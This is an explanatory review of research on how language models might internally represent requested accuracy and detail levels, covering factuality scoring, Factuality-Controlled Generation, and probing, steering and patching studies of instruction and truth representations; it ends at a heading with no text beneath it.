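# Whether language models represent constraints on accuracy and detail, and how such representations could be found

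## What the constraints are and what it means to represent them

A large language model is a program that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time. Its answers to questions usually mix true statements with false ones that read just as smoothly. Users can constrain the answer through the prompt. A factuality constraint specifies how much of a response must be correct or how confident the model must be in each claim. For example, a user may ask for only what the model is 90% sure of, or for an answer in which at least nine statements in ten are correct. An informativeness constraint, such as "give as much detail as you can" or "give the day as well as the year", specifies how much a response should contain or how specific it should be.

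Accuracy and detail often conflict. A biography that gives only the subject's name and profession is rarely wrong but not very useful. Each added date, prize or relative makes it more informative but might be wrong. A human writer can consider how sure they are of each statement, but it is much less clear what happens in a language model. When a prompt asks for 90% confidence, the model might represent both that demand and its own confidence as quantities that a researcher could find and measure. Or the prompt might only trigger a cautious style, with shorter answers and more hedges, and nothing inside the model would correspond to "90%".

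### Counting what is correct

Before anyone can ask for 90%, someone has to settle 90% of what. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, chose the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse for the purpose. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. For a response y, the score is

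f(y) = (atomic facts in y that a chosen source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over its responses, leaving out those in which it declined to answer. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but one pattern in the results matters for everything that follows: in all three, facts that came later in a response were markedly less accurate than facts that came early.

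The score measures only precision, so a response with two correct facts scores higher than one with forty facts and a single mistake. It also assumes that no one would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact counts equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The choice of source matters a great deal. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked claims from model-written biographies by web search, then rechecked them against the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that answered at length, precision was about twenty points lower against Wikipedia, which is twice the gap between a request for 80% and a request for 90%. A requested percentage therefore means little unless the source is specified.

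### Factuality-Controlled Generation

In January 2026 a research group proposed that users should be able to set this score in advance. Their framework, Factuality-Controlled Generation, takes a question together with a number c between 0 and 1, the requested level. The task is to produce a response y that does the following:

maximise informativeness(y), subject to f(y) ≥ c

The group trained a model on this task with synthetic examples. They split biographies into atomic facts and deleted the lowest-confidence facts until the rest met a given c. Each shortened text became the target answer for the original question plus that value of c. They deleted no more than c required, so training on these examples favors keeping every fact the constraint allows. They fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on data about 450 people and tested it on 183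 others. The table gives the share of responses that reached the requested level.

| Requested level c | No control | Request in the prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for a given level did not help; if anything, it did slightly worse than with no request. Training helped, and the average accuracy of the model's responses now rose with c, which it had not done before, but more than three quarters of the responses still missed the target at every level. On 183 people, the gain at 0.8 is about five biographies, which could easily be chance. The gain at 1.0, from none to about 43, is very unlikely to be chance.

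In the last column, the trained model met the strictest request more often than the mildest. This is odd, because a response with no errors satisfies a request for 0.8 as well as a request for 1.0. A likely reason is that requests for 1.0 produce very short answers, in which fewer facts have to be right. The results are also narrow. The group speaks of frontier models, but its reported experiments cover one 7B model, one language and one genre.

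### A threshold is not a share

"Say only what you are 80% sure of" sets a minimum confidence for each claim, while "at least 80% of what you say must be right", read as an expected share, sets a minimum only for the mean confidence. Suppose a model could state ten facts about someone, with accurate confidences of .99, .97, .95, .90, .85, .70, .60, .50, .40 and .30. Under the first constraint it can state the first five, whose mean confidence is .932. Under the second it can state the first eight, whose mean is .8075; a ninth would lower the mean to .762. The facts at .70, .60 and .50 are allowed because the more certain facts keep the mean above .8. The longer answer has about one and a half expected errors, and the shorter one has about a third of an error.

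Factuality-Controlled Generation scores an answer by the share of its facts that turn out to be correct, so an eight-fact answer reaches .8 only if at least seven facts are right. If the errors are independent, that happens about 51% of the time. A model could therefore aim perfectly at an expected share of .8 and still fail on about half of the biographies. The five-fact answer passes with probability .96. Under a request for 1.0, the eight-fact answer passes with probability .15, the five-fact answer with .70, and an answer made of the top two facts alone with .96. This makes brevity a very plausible explanation for the odd figure in the table.

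Researchers have built systems around both kinds of demand. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that assigns a confidence to each claim and keeps those at or above a cut-off. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) evaluates the response as a whole, by whether evidence supports every claim in it. The researchers used a statistical calibration method to filter claims, and stricter targets raised the rate of fully supported responses in all six configurations they tried. The rate rose because the filter kept fewer claims, which left many responses empty in some settings.

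The difference affects what a researcher can expect to find inside a model. A model can apply a per-claim threshold to each fact separately. If the constraint is instead a required share of correct claims, whether the .70 fact may stay depends on the other facts in the answer, so the model needs either a plan for the whole answer or a running record of what it has already written. Failing to find a fixed cut-off therefore does not show that the model ignores the constraint.

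### Three measures of informativeness

The simplest measure of detail is a count of facts. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version, min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number expected for the topic. Under this measure, an empty answer at least gets a low score. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods for improving factuality. The method with the highest precision on biographies, FAITH, scored .374 against .351 for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response. Its recall, the same ratio with K set at 20, was .019 against .472.

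Counts also have a weakness, since padding raises them. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies for every method that answered at length. Factuality-Controlled Generation also uses two definitions of informativeness. In some passages it means the number of facts a response mentions, right or wrong, and in others the amount of correct content. The two differ when a model adds details it is unsure of.

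*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses human judgement instead of a count. People rated answers to 817 questions, designed to draw out popular misconceptions, separately for truth and informativeness. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. "No comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model that always gave that answer would be perfectly truthful. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Unlike a count, this measure of informativeness depends on what the user asked, and one relevant sentence can earn full marks for it.

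Answers also differ in granularity, or how fine or coarse they are. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, which one can truthfully state as the United States or as Honolulu, Hawaii. A finer statement implies the coarser one, so the coarser one is always at least as probable. The scoring instructions in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) accordingly require a statement to receive at least as much confidence as any statement that implies it. A model can thus satisfy a factuality constraint either by dropping a doubtful fact or by stating it more coarsely. Replacing "Honolulu" with "the United States" makes the answer coarser without changing the number of facts, and whether a judge would call it less informative depends on whether the user wanted a city or a country. There is no reason to assume that a model represents the number of facts,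 granularity and informativeness with a single internal quantity.

### How a transformer turns a prompt into text

One problem the Factuality-Controlled Generation group left for later was "investigating how factuality and informativeness constraints are represented within a model's parameters". No published study appears to have addressed it since. Later work on the trade-off between factuality and informativeness has focused on training and filtering. For instance, Luo and colleagues teach models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. Understanding the open problem requires a rough idea of how a transformer works, since nearly all current language models are transformers.

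A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it assigns a probability to each possible next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model writes an answer by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it and repeating the process. It has a separate stage for drafting the answer and counting the doubtful facts only if training has taught it to write out a draft as text.

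Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update for one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

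Attn stands for a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position up to that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value receives. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, where a head brings "Golden Gate" into the vector at "Bridge" and an MLP combines the two into a feature for the landmark. After the last layer, another matrix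 turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. Because each head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the final scores are a sum of their individual contributions, which makes it meaningful to ask what each one did.

A prompt might ask for a biography with 90% of its facts correct. The "90" appears at one position near the start. For it to affect whether the model gives a marriage date two hundred tokens later, attention heads have to carry information about it to that later position, either directly or through positions in between.

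The matrices are the model's parameters, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every text. The vectors are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. A request for 90% accuracy in one conversation can therefore exist only in the activations. The parameters can hold a general tendency to extract such a number from a prompt and let it change what follows. The phrase "represented within a model's parameters" conflates the specific request with this general tendency, and the two require different evidence.

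### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small model, usually a linear classifier or a regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. To look for the requested level, c, a researcher would record the residual stream at the end of many prompts with different values of c and fit a regression from those vectors to c. If the regression predicts c well on new prompts, the activations carry information about c in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes this comparison from the philosophy of representation.

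Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. The researcher picks a direction in activation space, such as the average difference between activations under strict and lax requests. They then add a multiple of it to the residual stream during generation and observe whether the answers become more accurate or merely shorter.

Activation patching uses two runs of the model on prompts that differ in one respect, such as c = 0.5 and c = 0.9. The researcher stores activations from the strict run and substitutes them into the lax run at a chosen layer and position. If the lax prompt then produces the strict answer, those activations were enough to change the answer.

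### What satisfying a constraint would take

The task itself suggests four ingredients. They are an inference from what the constraint demands and no experiment has established them as a set.

- A confidence signal, some quantity in the activations that rises and falls with the chance that the next claim is correct.
- A record of the requested level, available wherever the answer could take on a new claim.
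- A rule that compares the two and favours or suppresses the claim. Under a share, the rule also needs some account of the claims already made.
- A setting for the amount of detail, which governs how many claims the answer contains and how fine they are.

A model can do well on a behavioural test with only a record of the request and a setting for length, and no confidence signal. Min and colleagues found that later facts are less accurate than earlier ones, so a model that simply stops sooner when the prompt contains a higher number will be more accurate as the number rises. The Factuality-Controlled Generation paper concludes that its trained model learned to include only facts of which it is sufficiently confident. That may be right, because the synthetic examples removed low-confidence facts wherever they appeared, which gave the model a reason to do more than stop early. But the reported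 rise in accuracy fits both explanations, and at equal accuracy the trained model conveyed only a little more information than the prompted one.

Failure is just as ambiguous. When a request in the prompt had no effect on Mistral-7B, the model may have lacked a usable signal of confidence, failed to register the number in the request, or had both the signal and the number but no rule to connect them. Retraining would have to supply something different in each case.

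### Decoding, use and place

The claim that a model "represents" a quantity can be weak or strong. The weakest version is that a researcher can decode the quantity from the activations. This is almost guaranteed for the requested level, c, at the token where the prompt states it, because the vector there is bound to reflect that number. A probe that recovers c at that token therefore shows only that the prompt contains it. Recovering c at the start of the seventh fact would be more interesting, because the information must have been carried forward from the prompt, but the model might still not use it.

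Whether the model uses the quantity is a separate question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Harding, on which activations represent something only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform its task. Barez and colleagues similarly require a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive. The 2025 paper objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the notion less general and so less explanatory. That objection is fair for a theory of representation, but it matters less here because the task is always to write an answer under a stated demand. Steering and patching can provide evidence of use that a probe alone cannot.

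The strongest claim is that one place in the model is responsible. Showing that the model uses a representation does not establish this, because twenty heads might each carry part of the requested level, with no single head essential. Successful steering does not establish it either. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, the behaviour in which a model declines a request. Researchers have found a direction that turns refusal on and off, but this does not show that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal. Disabling a component is no more reliable as a test. If disabling one head makes the accuracy target stop having any effect, that head may hold the target, or the model may need it to process numbers.

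## Three answers to the question

Research on other kinds of instruction suggests three accounts of what happens inside a model that has learned to obey requests such as "at least 90% of this must be right". On the separate-quantities view, the requested accuracy and the requested detail are distinct quantities in the activations, and a researcher could read each one and adjust it without changing the other. On the unused-ingredients view, the model has the information it needs, including some measure of its own confidence, but often fails to apply it. On the many-parts view, the behaviour comes from many interacting components, none of which represents the constraint, and the locations researchers report for it depend partly on their methods.

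The experiments behind these views concern keywords, recipes and trips to the car wash, so they apply to accuracy targets only by analogy. Different views can also be correct for different parts of the computation. For example, a model might represent its confidence as a single quantity but distribute the comparison between that confidence and the requested level across dozens of attention heads.

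### Separate quantities that a researcher can adjust

Early language models assigned each word a fixed vector, and in some of them "queen" minus "king" was close to "woman" minus "man". If the same difference appears in many such pairs, one vector represents gender, and adding it to the vector for a male noun gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the activations of a whole network. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation's position along it measures how strongly the concept is present.

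*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a condition for a yes-or-no attribute m. If the vector v represents m, adding a positive multiple of v to the activation h makes the attribute more probable:

Pr(m = 1 | h + αv) > Pr(m = 1 | h), for α > 0

The intervention should also leave unrelated concepts unchanged. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this requirement to earlier work on causal interventions. It is the hardest requirement to meet for accuracy. For example, a direction that raised accuracy by cutting every answer to two sentences would fail it.

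There are theoretical reasons to expect such directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that learning to predict the next token produces linear structure regardless of architecture, under a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts generate the words. Lee and colleagues object that proofs of this kind cover only the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Experiments provide broader support than the theory. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes studies that found directions for places, dates and the truth of statements.

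The linear representation hypothesis is false if it means that every concept is a direction. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is close to unfalsifiable, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name the model, the location, the feature and the dataset. For the requested level, c, the claim would be that at a given layer and token, some vector w and number b keep w·h + b within a stated average error of c over a stated set of prompts. Like any probe result, this would not show that the model uses c.

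One of the counterexamples is especially relevant because c is a number. Some models represent numbers as points on a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. A model could represent the numeral "90" on a spiral and strictness as a direction, and only strictness would help it decide which facts to leave out. If strictness is linear and changes evenly with c, the activations for a request of 0.7 should lie about halfway between those for 0.5 and 0.9, which is easy to check.

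A researcher can also miss a linear representation by looking for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished the player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A language model might similarly represent the margin by which its confidence in a fact exceeds c, and a probe for c alone would then do badly. Linear representations also seem to depend on frequency. Relations such as country and capital tend to be linear when the pairs often occur together in the training data, and researchers failed to find linear representations for rarer pairs such as company and chief executive. Requests for a numeric share of correct claims are presumably rare in ordinary text, so a model might not have a direction for them until someone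 trains it on such requests.

All this concerns concepts in general. *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on instructions in particular. The study combined the same 100 writing tasks with five types of instruction that a program can check, such as including a keyword, avoiding one, or ending with a set sentence. A linear probe was used to predict whether the response would comply, based on the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random compliant response above a random non-compliant one, so 0.5 is guessing.

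The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 across four chat models on new tasks with familiar types of instruction. They scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on types of instruction absent from their training data, and expanding the data from five types to 25 did not help. Steering along the probe's direction raised the share of successful responses by two to six percentage points, while steering in a random direction lowered it. Heo and colleagues inferred that no "global" direction for following instructions exists. They also found that their direction was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction.

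The failed transfer is consistent with the separate-quantities view, which holds that accuracy and detail have their own directions. A more serious problem is that the probe estimated whether the model would comply, and a signal of likely compliance with "do not use the word 'skills'" is different from a representation of the forbidden word. A similar probe on accuracy requests might detect prompts about famous people, for whom the model can easily meet any accuracy target.

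Later studies provide some evidence. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) compared activations for identical questions with and without one sentence telling the model to reason step by step, and found the two sets linearly separable. This is weak evidence, since fifteen extra tokens will almost always leave some trace in the activations. *SAIF* (2025) goes further by using a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary) to identify features involved in following instructions and to steer the model with them. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) is less encouraging. It found that internal states help somewhat in estimating whether a model has followed an instruction, but remain inadequate in more complex cases.

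*SAIF* comes closest to fully adopting the separate-quantities view, since it concludes that models encode instructions through interpretable features. Heo and colleagues hold this view for one type of instruction at a time. Neither work applies it to a requested level of accuracy.

### Ingredients that the model has but does not apply

In early 2026, most leading models answered "walk" when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, although the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that such failures are "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem". They mean that the model's activations contain the constraint, but the later computation that chooses the answer does not use it. They fully accept the unused-ingredients view, but they apply it to practical constraints that the user leaves unstated.

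They wrote 100 scenarios in four versions:

- Active: the original question, in which the hidden constraint applies.
- Removed: the same question, changed so that the constraint no longer applies.
- Explicit: the active version plus a sentence that states the constraint.
- Control: the active version plus a neutral sentence of similar length.

The removed version is valuable because a model that always gives the cautious answer does well on the active questions without inferring anything, but does badly on the removed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.6% of the active questions correctly and 60.4% of the removed ones. Of the 14 models tested, seven did clearly better on the active questions, two did better on the removed ones, and five were roughly balanced. Prompts that told models to reason step by step, or to list preconditions first, raised accuracy on the active questions by one to four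 points on average but widened the gap between the two versions by more than 40 points.

Accuracy targets can lead to the same confusion, because shortening an answer can be enough to raise its accuracy. The equivalent of removing the question would be asking for a biography of someone the model knows thoroughly, where a 90% target gives it no reason to leave anything out.

Li and colleagues then studied two open models. They trained a probe at the last token of the prompt to distinguish active from removed questions, and measured whether its output rose with the model's preference for the right answer over the tempting one. Finally, they copied the activation at the last token of the explicit prompt into the active and removed prompts and measured the effect in nats, a unit of log-probability. A shift of one nat multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 2.7.

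| Measure | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Correlation of probe output with preference for the right answer | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Effect of patch on active questions | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| Effect of patch on removed questions | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

In Qwen3-14B, the patch multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 on the active questions and did little harm on the removed ones. It had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that the constraint is present in both models, but GPT-OSS-20B does not use it in its decision.

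The study's behavioural evidence is more convincing than its evidence about the models' internals. Active and removed questions differ in their wording, so a probe could separate them without detecting a constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already 87.5% accurate at layer 4, close to its best accuracy at any layer, and layer 4 is early for the model to have inferred the constraint. The correlation meant to measure routing was lower in the model that the patch repaired. The patch replaced the entire vector at the last token, so its effect need not come from the direction the probe found. The paper mentions a control with donors from shuffled scenarios but reports no result from it.

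The null result for GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret. Before any patch, the model's average preference for the right answer on the removed questions was 0.05 nats, practically zero, yet it answered 87% of them correctly. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may well determine the answer in tokens after the one Li and colleagues patched. They acknowledge that patching several layers might work even though patching one did not.

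*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) found nearly the reverse in a recipe experiment, where models applied their constraints but could not list them. Agarwal trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One learned by imitating recipes with those ingredients replaced, and the other was rewarded for leaving them out. When asked which ingredients they would use for a dish, the trained models avoided all five for about 90% of dishes, compared with 4% before training. But when asked to list what a traditional chef would use that they would avoid, they named on average 0.16 and 0.07 of the five, compared with 0.48 before training.

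A probe at the end of the prompt predicted with 83.8% accuracy whether each ingredient would be missing from the recipe. A rule that ignores the activations and uses only how often the model avoids each ingredient scored 77.4%. The probe's advantage over this rule came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between cuisines, so the probe may have picked up the cuisine instead of the constraint. The model's own answer when asked what it would use predicted the recipe better than any probe, at 87.8%.

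Listing the ingredients one would use is nearly the same task as writing the recipe, so the agreement may show only that the model behaves consistently, not that it inspects its own constraints. Still, the agreement casts doubt on the assumption that a probe will reveal more than the model's answers do. Agarwal does not favour any of the three views and concludes only that behaviour, self-report and probing measure different things.

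After training, the recipe models also dropped the five ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use. The untrained model included at least one of them for 93% of dishes, the imitating model for 36% and the rewarded model for 14%. Training had taught them to suppress certain words in almost any context. Agarwal then tried to reward the model for avoiding the ingredients when it answered as itself and including them when it described a chef, but it ended up including them nearly everywhere. A requested accuracy level also requires conditional behavior, since a model should omit a doubtful date at c = 0.9 but may keep it at c = 0.5. The Mistral-7B model trained in Factuality-Controlled Generation could have learned a simpler rule, such as leaving out dates and prizes whenever c is high.

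On the unused-ingredients view, the untrained Mistral-7B fails because its confidence signal is not connected to the number in the prompt. If models reliably decline questions when their confidence is low, then the signal affects at least one decision, and proponents of the view would have to explain why it does not affect this one.

### Many parts and no single location

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied where a language model stores an instruction after reading it. They used the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open family of models. Each prompt consisted of an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by a query, in this case an adjective. They ran the query with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction. At the filler's position, they inserted the activations that the model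 had computed at the last token of the real instruction. If the right answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens, the inserted activations had carried the instruction.

The answer did climb, so by the final full stop the model had formed a compact summary of the instruction that it could apply to a later query. For accuracy requests, this suggests looking first at the end of the sentence that states the target.

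The summaries were linear in one sense and not in another. Bigoulaeva and colleagues reworded each instruction 200 times, and a linear probe identified the underlying task with more than 98% accuracy. But the effects of the inserted vectors did not add up:

effect(layers i and j together) ≥ effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

When the instruction was to say whether an animal can fly, inserting layers 3 and 7 together improved the ranking far more than inserting either alone. The advantage of inserting both layers was statistically significant for every model and task. Suppose each layer alone improves a score by 0.02 and the two together improve it by 0.40. A researcher who patches one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore reject the common assumption that each component has one causal role.

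Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads connect the end of the instruction to the answer, though only in the 1B models. Different instructions used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different ones in the later layers. They interpret this to mean that the summary selects which later circuit (a group of cooperating components) processes the query. Base models already formed separable summaries before any instruction training, and the researchers attribute the summaries' role in selecting circuits to later training. That part of their account fits the unused-ingredients view equally well.

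Bigoulaeva and colleagues provide evidence that tests of single parts can mislead, though they do not fully hold the many-parts view, since they describe instruction representations as "fairly localized". The failed transfer in Heo and colleagues' probes gives the many-parts view a little support, because it counts against a shared mechanism for obeying instructions. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a little more in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. They gave five models prompts with up to 20 constraints and found that compliance varied with the type, number and position of the constraints, and that some constraints helped or hindered one another. But this evidence is purely behavioural, and two completely separate internal quantities would also interfere if both affected the choice of the same next word.

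No one in this group argues outright that a constraint has no location. The best argument for that position is that, to meet a required share, the model has to combine the request, its confidence in the next fact and a record of the earlier facts. It computes these at different positions and probably in different layers. A one-word answer to "state its antonym" requires far less coordination, and even there, looking at single layers understated the effect. The methodological half of the view would gain support if edits at randomly chosen heads worked about as well as edits at heads chosen with a probe.

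This answer is weak because it can be made to fit nearly any result. Every failed search for a location seems to confirm it, and a successful search can always be attributed to the method. It can be tested only if it makes a positive prediction, such as that certain edits made together will have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

### What each view predicts

None of these researchers has applied their view to a model trained to obey a requested level, so the predictions in the table are inferences. They concern activations at the start of each new fact in an answer, where recovering c is not trivial. Even a clear probe result would leave much unsettled, because the views differ more about how the model will change with training and how it will respond to several edits at once.

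| View | What a probe would find | What an edit would do | What the weight changes would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantities | After training, c is readable along one direction and the amount of detail along another. | Moving along the direction for c changes accuracy in proportion to the size of the edit, even when length stays fixed. | A few components that write or read the direction for c account for most of the effect. Undoing their changes removes the control. |
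| Unused ingredients | Confidence and c are readable before training about as well as afterwards. | The same edit to c or to confidence does little before training and changes which facts appear afterwards. | The directions barely move. The important changes lie in later components that connect them to the choice of the next claim. |
| Many parts | Information about c is readable at many layers, and the layers where the probe does best are no guide to where edits work. | Single edits do little. Edits at several layers together do more than the sum of their separate effects. | Small changes across many layers matter jointly. Undoing the changes in any one layer has little effect. |

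## Whether models carry a signal of truth or only of familiarity

A model can keep its true claims and drop its false ones only if something in its activations differs between them. All three views need such a difference. Researchers have reported one many times and call it a truth direction, but they disagree about what it tracks. The truth reading is that it tracks whether a statement is correct, as far as the model's training allows. The recall reading is that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject or guessing. The two readings usually make the same predictions, because what a model has learned well is mostly right, but they differ on falsehoods that the model recalls with confidence.

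### How to build a truth probe

For a truth probe, the researcher uses statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and takes the activations from one layer, usually at the last token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then subtract the average activation μ from each activation h and fit a logistic classifier:

P(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

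Fitting adjusts the vector w until true statements get values near 1 and false ones get values near 0. The fitted w is the truth direction for that layer.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, use a difference of means instead of a classifier. They take fifty multiple-choice questions Q and compute

d = average over questions of [h(Q, right answer) − average of h(Q, wrong answers)]

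after scaling every activation to length one. The dot product of d with a new answer's activation is that answer's score. This did about as well as a logistic classifier trained on the same examples. The choice of contrast mattered much more. When they compared right answers with no answer at all, the direction mostly recorded that the prompt contained an answer. In Gemma-2-2B it chose the right option for 27.6% of science questions, worse than the 44.4% from the model's own probabilities. The contrast with wrong answers reached 66.5%.

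Most of these studies report AUROC, the ranking score that Heo and colleagues used for their compliance probes. A score of .5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe has the order exactly backwards.

Marks and Tegmark made the best-known early case for a truth direction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). According to Poulis and colleagues, the directions Marks and Tegmark found carried over to new topics and sentence structures, but the two tested only factual statements, and only at selected layers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues found that probes carried over between similar tasks but not dissimilar ones, and concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

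### One direction or several

Poulis and colleagues tested how far probes transfer, using nine tasks about cities and arithmetic, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on plain statements about which country a city is in was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probe was systematically wrong on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", with scores close to 0.

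A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would produce this result, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth without changing which names it pairs. So in the early layers, a "truth" probe can do very well by detecting familiarity. But in the middle layers, the same kind of probe also classified negations correctly, so the activations there carry more than the association between two names. This is good evidence that models carry a signal of truth, though it covers only easy cases, where the truth depends on a well-learned association and whether the statement contains "not".

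*Truth is Universal* (2024) had earlier explained the trouble with negation by two directions, one that tracks truth however the sentence is phrased and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues followed both through the layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier paper had analysed, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The two directions together therefore seem to describe an intermediate stage of the computation.

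Probes had more lasting trouble with counting. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names, a probe trained on that task scored .82, but a probe trained on the two-city version scored only .57. Probes for one-step sums also did worse on two-step sums, and worse still on three-step sums. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline. Most atomic facts in a biography need only one retrieval, but "she won three of her five titles before 1990" needs more, and a probe trained on simple facts could easily misjudge it.

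In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built sets of definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements and used them to probe Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of statement scored above .95 on that kind and also worked well on the others. Ying and colleagues propose that the same model contains truth directions of every degree of generality. As evidence, they fitted probes to all the kinds at once, removed the directions these probes found, and fitted new probes to what remained. The new probes still worked well on the kind of statement they were trained on but were near chance on the others.

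The same paper gives a reason to distrust a common argument that models represent different kinds of truth separately. Researchers often infer this from a low cosine between two truth directions, where 1 means the directions are parallel and 0 means they are at right angles. The activations in this study had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than a hundred of them, so the rest contributed mostly noise to the cosine. When Ying and colleagues weighted each dimension by how much the data vary along it, the cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

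Armstrong and colleagues used the ordinary cosine to compare directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. The values were below .16 in three of their five models, and they concluded that language models represent each notion of correctness in a separate subspace. But in one of those three models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction raised accuracy on biology questions by 20 percentage points, while the direction fitted to biology questions did not raise it. The low cosine in that model may therefore only show that the biology direction was a noisy estimate.

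Even a direction that transfers well may have little effect on what the model writes. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-odds of the right answer against a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds by .05 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the log-odds by .07. Steering barely helped on questions where the model had initially preferred the wrong answer, so at best it made the model slightly more confident in answers it already had right.

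### Answers the model wrote itself

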